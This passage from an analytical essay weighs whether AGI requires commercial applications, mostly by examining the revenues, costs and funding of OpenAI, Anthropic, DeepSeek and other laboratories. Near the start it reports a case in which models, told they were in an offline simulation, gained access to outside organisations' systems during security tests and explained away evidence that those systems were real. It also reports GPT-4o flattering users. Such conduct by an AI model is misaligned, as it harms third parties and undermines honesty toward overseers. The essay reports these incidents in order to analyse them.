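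Another reply is to test more before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how researchers first confine a model to isolated test environments, then monitor it closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse when the public gets access. That month OpenAI also began letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A check just before release would come too late to prevent any damage a model does during training.

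Models have already done such damage during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which the company's models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that they had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

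No customer was involved, so a developer can discover serious misbehaviour without a product. But outsiders still bore the consequences, as they might have after a careless release. Anthropic had not learned from its earlier audits that the problem was this severe. The company says building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. That is the best remaining argument for iterative deployment, because developers can observe that behaviour directly in real use.

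### From finding a fault to fixing it

When OpenAI learned that GPT-4o flattered people, it knew what to fix but not how to train a model that was both agreeable and honest. It first brought back an older model, then added tests for flattery. Those tests can show whether a new training method works, but researchers still have to find the method. Results that Meta published almost 18 months later show that current models still become more sycophantic when they have information about the user.

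Anthropic had far more detailed evidence, including complete records of its models' actions and written reasoning, but could not find a single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. More training on alignment tasks did reduce the problem in a separate test, but this result came from training experiments, which needed no customers.

Fixing one fault can also create another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of GPT-6.1 Astra that a developer has to keep a model within its task without making it lazy when it "hits friction". Users can complain about overreach and laziness, but their complaints won't show researchers how to train a model that avoids both.

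Fixing faults such as flattery can still matter for general capability. A model that accepts a scientist's mistaken premise will give worse answers however much it knows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy. But a fault supports the technical claim that AGI needs applications only if developers must fix it to reach AGI and can find it only through outside use. Flattery does not meet the second condition, because tests with staff, simulated users or invented profiles can reveal it. A laboratory without a product could run the same tests, though it might not think to if nobody was asking its model for personal advice.

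## How far application revenue pays for AI research

A laboratory can hire people to look for the faults that users would have found, but it needs money to pay them and to buy or rent chips for every training run. The financial argument for applications is that only their revenue can cover these costs all the way to AGI. Company accounts can test part of this claim, because they show how much customers pay and how much other funders must cover.

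### OpenAI's change of mind

In 2019, OpenAI preferred not to sell products. When it announced an investment from Microsoft, OpenAI called a product the "most obvious way to cover costs" but said that building one "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in TechTalks). It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

The next year OpenAI released a product anyway, an API that lets other companies' software send requests to its models and pay for the answers. OpenAI (2020) explained that selling products was one way to get "enough funding to succeed". This is weaker than the financial claim because it allows for other sources of funding. OpenAI also hoped to learn what goes wrong when people use AI in the real world.

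By OpenAI's own account, the worry about focus was at least partly mistaken. The company wrote that the API had pushed it to concentrate on general-purpose AI. Many of its teams also used the API, which freed them to do research instead of running large computer systems.

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a loop in which computing power leads to better models, which lead to better products and more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity and annualised revenue both grew about tenfold, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts and from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show that revenue paid for the added computing power, because they would look much the same if investors had paid for most of it and revenue had followed.

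### How much of OpenAI's costs its customers cover

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue therefore covered 48% of its adjusted costs, which were about $20.9 billion.

The operating margin, which is the operating result divided by revenue, also gives the share of costs that revenue covers. If the margin is m, that share is 1 / (1 − m). OpenAI's margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, so the share rose from 40% to 48%.

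"Adjusted" means the company left out some costs. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, puts stock-based pay, the largest known omission, at $2.6 billion for the quarter. Including it lowers the share to about 43%. That figure is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for that year.

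| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, audited | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Second quarter of 2026, adjusted | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $16.8 billion | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2026, adjusted | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026, with share-based pay | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% |

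OpenAI's revenue covers a growing share of its costs, but the shortfall is growing too. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue.

OpenAI used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, much less than its operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Share-based pay accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference. Employees receive shares instead of money, which leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, enough for almost five years at the first quarter's rate, though its costs have risen since.

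### What is left after serving customers

These percentages overstate how much customers contribute to research, because OpenAI spends much of the money they pay on answering their requests. A better measure is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. In the first quarter, OpenAI's gross margin was 39%, so about $2.2 billion of its $5.7 billion in revenue was left for other expenses. Those expenses, including research, sales and administration, were about $11.5 billion, so customers paid for about 19% of them.

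At that margin, a company needs about $2.56 of revenue for each dollar it spends on research, before paying any sales staff. Free users make research harder to fund. OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of people who don't pay for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Some of them may later subscribe or see advertisements, but until then they add computing costs without bringing in revenue.

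Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research computing went to experiments and other development work, and only a small part to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. OpenAI's revenue that year was $3.7 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026). After paying to run models for users, OpenAI would have had $1.7 billion left, enough to cover about a third of its research computing if none of that went to salaries.

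Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Suppose a laboratory uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers and the other 40,000 for research. New customers then need 10,000 more. If the laboratory can rent those chips for less than the new customers pay, researchers keep their chips and the laboratory has some extra money for research. If nobody has chips to rent, the laboratory must turn customers away or cut its research computing by a quarter.

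Companies can often take a middle course and rent chips at short notice for a high price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. According to its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), such computing power "currently costs significantly more" than what it gets under long contracts. Suppose, with invented prices, that a chip earns $1.60 an hour serving customers. Renting it for $1 an hour under a long contract leaves 60 cents for research, while renting it at short notice for $1.50 leaves only 10 cents.

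Laboratories could change how they divide their chips between customers and research as models do more of the research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan. A chip used to run an AI researcher might then be worth more to the laboratory than one used to serve customers, and a company with enough cash would have a reason to sell less.

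### Anthropic, where customers pay nearly everything

Anthropic's customers cover a much larger share of its costs. The first-quarter figures below are its first-half totals minus its second-quarter results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Costs | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 74% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
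| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $5 billion for short-term computing power and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 15%, which excludes both these charges and share-based pay. By that measure, revenue covered about 118% of costs, compared with 48% for OpenAI.

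The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays a partner $100, the partner keeps $20, and the developer has other costs of $160. If the developer counts only its own share, its revenue is $80, which covers 50% of its costs. If it counts the whole sale, the partner's $20 becomes a cost, so its revenue is $100 and covers 56% of its $180 in costs. The loss is $80 either way. Differences of this kind are too small to explain the gap between the two companies.

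Anthropic's revenue overtook its spending on computing and infrastructure within a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.3 billion on these in the first half of 2025, about twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion and had revenue of $16.3 billion. That revenue would have covered the spending even if all of it had gone to research.

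The filing does report a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half year, but most of it is unrelated to the cost of AI. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as an expense.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and concludes that it has spent very little. This suggests that the company spent only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources. But investors' money was more important than that figure implies. Much of the $141 billion arrived late, including $65 billion in May 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic could not have built Claude without earlier investors, who paid for research when customers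 could not have.

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use of its models, with a smaller part from subscriptions. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had a year before. OpenAI is also moving toward business customers, who now supply more than half of its revenue. The applications that fund frontier research are therefore mainly business tools.

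Competition could still reduce application revenue. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI cut prices on two of its newest models after corporate customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. If rivals can soon offer similar models for less, a laboratory may have many customers but little money left for research.

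### Smaller companies and companion apps

Anthropic's accounts show that a funding loop can work, but it is one of the most successful AI companies in the world. The results of MiniMax and Zhipu, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are closer to what an earlier-stage developer might expect. According to its listing prospectus, MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, its prospectus says, and often installs models on the customers' own computers.

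| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53.4 million | 190.9 million yuan |
| Research and development | $180.3 million | 1,594.7 million yuan |
| Revenue as a share of research spending | 30% | 12% |
| Gross margin | 23% | 50% |
| Gross profit as a share of research spending | 7% | 6% |

After paying to serve its customers, each company had enough revenue left to cover only about a fifteenth of its research costs. That share was almost the same whether the company sold to businesses or consumers. MiniMax appears to do much better if we look only at revenue, because that leaves out the high cost of running its apps.

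MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, brought in roughly $19 million, about 35% of the company's revenue. That equals a tenth of its research spending, before subtracting the cost of running the apps. Investors paid for most of the remaining research spending. MiniMax set aside roughly $440 million from its share sale for research, which would last around 22 months at the spending rate in the table.

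Character.AI had a far more popular companion service, with around 20 million monthly users, but still stopped training its own large models. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on language models at Google, founded the company to build AGI. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and hired both founders and part of their research team. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models and focus on post-training and the product. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a very large start-up to finance easily. His successor, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* in 2025 that the company had given up its founders' ambition to build AGI.

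Millions of companion chats gave Character.AI plenty of feedback but not enough money to keep competing. Google also hired many of the people who knew how to train its models, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of revenue. MiniMax kept going with a similar product, though its companion revenue was also small compared with its research costs. The two companies differed in their access to capital and in whether their founders stayed. Neither case supports the idea that companion chat alone can pay for AGI.

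### Who pays the rest

Before OpenAI had customers, it relied partly on donations. It says it received about $130 million in total as a non-profit. That would cover about 14 hours of its adjusted costs at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Founders and donors can fund a new laboratory, as the hedge fund behind DeepSeek did, but few people could fund one of OpenAI's present size for long.

A parent company can pay much more for AI research. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Lenders and shareholders trust it with such sums largely because of its advertising business, which it built before it had a chatbot. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI laboratory, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 share sale and can offer investors a stake in its rocket and satellite businesses as well as in AI.

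These companies are counterexamples to the strict financial claim only if we treat their older businesses as unrelated to AI. That is harder to do for search than for rockets, because Google uses AI to rank results and choose advertisements. Some of the money that pays for its research therefore already comes from applications of earlier AI. But a laboratory that can draw on search revenue doesn't need to earn anything from its newest model for some time.

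Suppliers can also be investors. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and one of its main backers. When a supplier invests in its own customer, part of the investment comes back as payment for chips. This lets the laboratory spend more than outsiders would lend it, but if the laboratory fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer.

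Governments have so far mostly taken small stakes in AI companies. City funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu before its listing, and Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* lists Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, among Anthropic's investors. A large state could afford much more, but it would have to make AGI a national priority to match OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's adjusted costs are running at about $84 billion a year, more than three times NASA's annual budget. A government could avoid the part of that cost that comes from serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

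### What investors are buying

Independent laboratories get most of their money beyond revenue from investors, who may invest only because they see customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. The first part of the round raised $11 billion, almost exactly OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for one quarter. In May, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion.

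At multiples like these, revenue growth helps a company fund research both directly and by raising the price at which it can sell shares. If investors value a company at 20 times its revenue, another $1 billion in annual sales raises its value by $20 billion. The company can then raise a further $1 billion for research by selling new shares worth 5% of that increase. A fall in revenue would reduce both sources of funding.

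Investors seem to watch how sales compare with spending. In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power for AI, fell by more than 30% while investors were comparing the cost of AI infrastructure with its revenue. A valuation multiple of 20 or 25 makes sense only to investors who expect sales to grow a lot.

This doesn't prove that revenue persuades investors. A better model attracts both customers and investors, so valuations and sales would rise together even if investors cared only about the chance of AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before OpenAI had any sales. Investors have provided far larger sums since then, but they have also had far more evidence that the technology works. To separate the effect of sales from that of better models, we would need to see whether a laboratory could still raise tens of billions of dollars if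 its models kept improving while its sales stalled.

Investors in Anthropic have also accepted limited control over how it spends their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust could choose a majority of the board. Shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to cut research in favour of quick profits, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money later.

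### Whether laboratories could do without the revenue

The strict financial claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI reached the frontier and has stayed there while its revenue covered less than half of its costs. The revenue left after paying to serve customers covered less than a fifth of its other spending. Investors can evidently cover a leading laboratory's losses for years.

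But how long they will pay for it depends on how much it costs. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion over about two decades for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares, the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these funds cover only about a quarter of its commitments.

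Customers will have to pay most of the rest, or new investors will, hoping that customers repay them later. Spread evenly over 20 years, the payments would average $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The plan is therefore possible, but it depends on customers staying, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time. If many left, Anthropic would still owe the money and might have to take it from research.

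These commitments overstate the cost of reaching AGI, though, because Anthropic needs much of the computing power to serve its customers. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's success depends on access to computing power, which is as true of its sales as of its research. A laboratory with no customers could spend the same amount on research with a much smaller budget. Without the direct cost of serving customers, OpenAI's total first-quarter costs would have been $11.5 billion instead of $15 billion, and dropping sales and support would have saved more.

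That would still come to more than $40 billion a year. Google could pay this from its other businesses, and a large government could pay it from taxes. An independent laboratory without sales would have to raise it from investors every year, which nobody has yet done on this scale. Application revenue is therefore one of several sources of money, and it matters most to laboratories without a wealthy parent company. If the cost of frontier research keeps rising, these laboratories will find it harder to do without customers. A much cheaper way to train capable models would weaken the financial argument for applications.

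## Laboratories that put research before products

DeepSeek built models that competed with the best in the world with almost no funding from customers. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. If AGI requires applications, laboratories like these should eventually fall behind or start selling products.

These laboratories only partly test whether AGI requires applications. DeepSeek has had some users, since it has sold access to its models since 2024. American export rules limit the chips it can buy, and a shortage of chips could hold it back as much as a shortage of customers. It also learned from companies with plenty of chips and customers, so a laboratory may be able to do without applications only because others have them. In an interview for *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he expected start-ups to have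 their own large models within about a year, because OpenAI had led the way and the methods were in published papers and code.

### DeepSeek on hedge-fund money

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was buying AI chips long before ChatGPT. It spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 graphics chips, then 1 billion yuan on one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few chips and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. In 2023, High-Flyer set up DeepSeek to work on AGI.

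Liang said then that DeepSeek would not build applications "prematurely". Research costs more than copying a known model, he explained, because it takes many experiments and comparisons rather than a few training runs. He had talked to venture capital funds and found them a poor match, because they eventually need to sell their shares and so want products early. High-Flyer would instead pay from its research budget, and Liang said it could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

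He held the same position in the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, and the real obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. He hoped other companies would build businesses on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek would then not need applications of its own, though he did not rule them out.

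Liang also said that a company that wants a product quickly can reasonably copy the design of Meta's Llama models, but he thought AGI required new designs that get more out of limited computing power. One result was multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a language model stores about earlier tokens as it writes to between 5% and 13% of the usual size. The idea came from a young researcher's own interest, and a team spent months making it work. Customers had no part in developing it, although they benefited from the low prices that followed.

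DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. A month later, a person close to the company said it was in no hurry to raise money or start new commercial activities, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*. The person doubted that DeepSeek could keep this up, because larger training runs still produced better models and it was hard to stay ahead through better algorithms alone.

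DeepSeek depended little on sales. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that the company had a net loss of 935 million yuan in 2025, on revenue of about 47 million yuan. Customers therefore covered roughly 5% of its costs.

### Why it turned to investors

DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, 11 times the price of High-Flyer's largest computer in 2021. High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan that year. At an assumed 2% annual fee, it would have earned 2 billion yuan before any share of its clients' profits, far too little to cover DeepSeek's 2026 spending. 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's first funding round, also cites growing competition for researchers.

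Liang protected the laboratory's priorities through the terms of DeepSeek's funding deal. Most investors had to invest through partnerships he managed, received no votes in DeepSeek, and could not sell for five years. A state AI fund was the exception, investing 1 billion yuan directly and receiving votes. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest investor, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan.

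Reports differ on how much DeepSeek raised in 2026 because their figures describe different stages of two separate rounds. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) gave 70 billion yuan, or $10 billion. Fortune's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) gave $7 billion. Later headlines gave $7.5 billion in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* and $15 billion in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

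| Round and stage | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First round, planned in May | 70 billion yuan ($10 billion) | TMTPost |
| First round, closed in June | about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | Jiang |
| Second round, early aim in July | at least 10 billion yuan | Fortune |
| Second round, target by September | about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | The Information |
| Second round, completed in October | about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) | TechNode |

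Fortune's $7 billion is a rounded figure for the first funding round. Outside investors contributed only about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) of that round, and Liang contributed the rest. Reported valuations differ depending on whether they include the new money. Jiang's 400 billion yuan includes it. Subtracting it leaves 350 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, which is consistent with 机器之心's figure of more than $50 billion.

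DeepSeek's second funding round grew because investors wanted to put in more than the company had asked for. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the company raised its target twice. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) says the money is for training, computing power and hiring.

### Whether DeepSeek is becoming a business

DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, ten times the total for 2025, and its net loss was about 715 million. By that measure, customers covered about 40% of its costs, close to OpenAI's share, but the same revenue equals only 4% of what DeepSeek spent on AI infrastructure. The loss is much smaller than the spending, probably because accountants spread the price of a chip over the years it is in use. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against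 subtracting infrastructure spending from revenue to calculate a loss, because the two are different financial measures. The spending is still the better guide to who is paying for the expansion, and the money came overwhelmingly from sources other than customers.

DeepSeek's pricing has also changed. In 2024, Liang said that the company set its prices slightly above cost because it wanted neither to subsidise customers nor to make excessive profits. In the first seven months of 2026, it kept 82.9% of its API revenue after paying the direct cost of providing the service. In August, it raised the peak price for text generated by V4-Pro from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens, still far below the $25 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.

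By September, DeepSeek's sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, which would cover about a third of its infrastructure spending at the pace of the first seven months. DeepSeek also hired a former venture investor as finance chief that month and is preparing to list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 完成千亿元人民币新一轮融资*.

Investors still did not value DeepSeek mainly for its sales. They valued it at about $74 billion before the second round's money came in, or 74 times its annualised revenue, compared with about 25 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that some investors based their price on the company's future models and its chance of achieving AGI. Fast growth can also justify a high multiple, so the multiple alone doesn't show how much of the price reflects hopes of AGI and how much reflects hopes of sales. But DeepSeek shows that a laboratory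 can raise $15 billion with a fiftieth of OpenAI's revenue.

### How good its models are

How DeepSeek compares with other labs depends heavily on the test. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of results on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the leading model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was 3%, down from 15% early in the year.

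A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. For the first time, most of the index consisted of tests with private questions or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to train on, deliberately or by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best model from a developer that publishes its models' weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On the previous version, the best such model trailed the leader by only 3 points.

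*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the index, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Compared with other models, it did much better on one part of the index, 132 coding tasks from real software projects, graded on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. It scored 28% there, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, although Argon scored 50 on the whole index.

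This pattern fits a laboratory that has put coding first. It also fits the view that applications improve models, since the companies with the most customers lead the new index, which gives more weight to long practical tasks. But those companies also have more chips and buy more training data. The comparison with Anthropic's largest models is also partly one of size, because Flash models are DeepSeek's lighter, cheaper line.

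### What Liang reportedly told investors

The most detailed account of DeepSeek's strategy is a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026, which began circulating online in July. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated selected answers and said the recording was unofficial and unconfirmed by Liang. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. But a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune says DeepSeek paused its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. This suggests the reports had some basis, though it doesn't confirm any particular sentence. Jiang also had a source who heard Liang say at the meeting that DeepSeek was interested only in what makes models more intelligent.

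In the transcript, Liang says he thinks the fastest route to AGI is a model that DeepSeek itself finds useful, because it helps staff build the next version sooner. He adds that a model good for DeepSeek will probably be good for others. He says AI is already very useful in the company's research, but it works alongside people and not yet by itself.

He most wants to solve continual learning, the research problem of making a model that keeps learning from experience after its training. He says nobody has a method that works. He compares the search for one to a lucky dip, which needs many people thinking about the problem but few chips and no full-time team. If someone succeeds, he expects general intelligence to follow easily. Until then, he says, developers have to build general intelligence by hand, which takes a lot of data and labour.

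Liang's remark about data shows how high that cost is. He says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, because the company cannot afford as much expert annotation as its American rivals and experts cost as much in China as in the United States. Later in the same meeting, he says the bottleneck is time, not money, because American companies started earlier. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek was short of money before the funding round and the new funds could not speed up recruiting and training annotators. Liang expects Chinese developers to largely solve the data problem within a year.

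Liang also rejects a comparison with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, because Bell Labs did not have to sell anything and DeepSeek does. "The government won't give me a single cent", he says. He was talking about support that a company does not have to earn, whereas the state fund that invested 1 billion yuan in the round received shares in return. He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses in 2026. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could survive by focusing on selling access to its models.

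One of Liang's answers shows a risk of having few demanding customers. He calls hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, a product problem that better post-training could solve but that is not a priority. A law firm paying for the model would probably disagree, and so might a researcher who measures general capability, since a model that cannot distinguish learned facts from invented ones is worse at most intellectual work. Artificial Analysis includes avoiding hallucination in its index. DeepSeek evidently knows about the problem without pressure from customers, but that pressure might have made fixing it a higher priority.

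### Laboratories with no product at all

Safe Superintelligence has gone further than DeepSeek and does not even sell access to a model. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion. He argued that this bought more research than it seemed to, because rivals that raise more spend much of it on serving customers and on the engineers, salespeople and features that a product needs. He also said that showing a new idea works does not require the largest possible training run. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and the answer would become clear later.

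OpenAI's spending supports only part of this argument. At the rate Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, $3 billion would have lasted about seven months. But at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, even excluding the direct cost of serving customers, it would last about four weeks. Safe Superintelligence can compete only if its ideas need far less computing power than its rivals' methods, or if investors pay for much more computing power once an idea works.

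Safe Superintelligence had released no model when Sutskever gave the interview. Its funding is therefore evidence that investors were willing to pay for a famous researcher's judgement, but it does not yet show whether the approach produces general capability.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company raised about $2 billion that summer, before it had a product, and in October launched Tinker, a service for adapting open models to particular uses. It could already pay for research, so the launch does not show that it ran out of money. A service for researchers also brings in feedback from people who do similar work.

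### Internal use in place of customers

A laboratory that uses its own models gets feedback from people who know how the models work and can change them. An engineer who sees a model misread an experiment can check the model's training data the same afternoon, which a customer can't do. But there is less of this feedback than customers would provide, and it is less varied. If 1,000 engineers each made 200 requests a day, they would make 200,000 in total, compared with the 400 million that Cursor's Tab model handles. If error falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data, 2,000 times as much data would cut error by a little more than half. The lack of variety is a greater problem, because engineers rarely ask for help with a tenancy dispute or a frightened patient.

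People who favour internal use can accept this, because they want a model that is good at AI research and can help invent a method for learning any job. They don't expect staff to supply examples of every job. Coding is central to this plan. TechNode reports that Liang prioritises coding agents because they improve both DeepSeek's products and its research.

Faster coding can only shorten development so much if other work stays slow. Suppose a new model takes 100 days, half of them spent labelling data, and AI makes everything except the labelling ten times faster. The other work then takes five days instead of 50, but the model still takes 55 days in total. If half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, better coding agents will speed up its research much less than you would expect from their coding scores, unless the agents can also label data.

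Research also depends on choosing the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The tested model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. If the expert's experiments took 100 hours of chip time, the model would have needed about 43 for the same progress. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

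A laboratory short of chips would benefit most from such a model, because the laboratory could learn more from each experiment. But eight tasks don't show whether a model can decide which problem deserves a year's work. Finding a method for continual learning, as Liang describes it, is one such problem.

Mathematics gives stronger evidence that a model can make discoveries before any customer uses it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

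Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes how an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT in October, with no human input. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but many believed that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. In the new algorithm, it grows more slowly, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science.

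Neither result required anyone to use the models for paid work, but both were in mathematics, where experts or proof-checking software can establish whether an answer is right.

### The objection that customers paid for it

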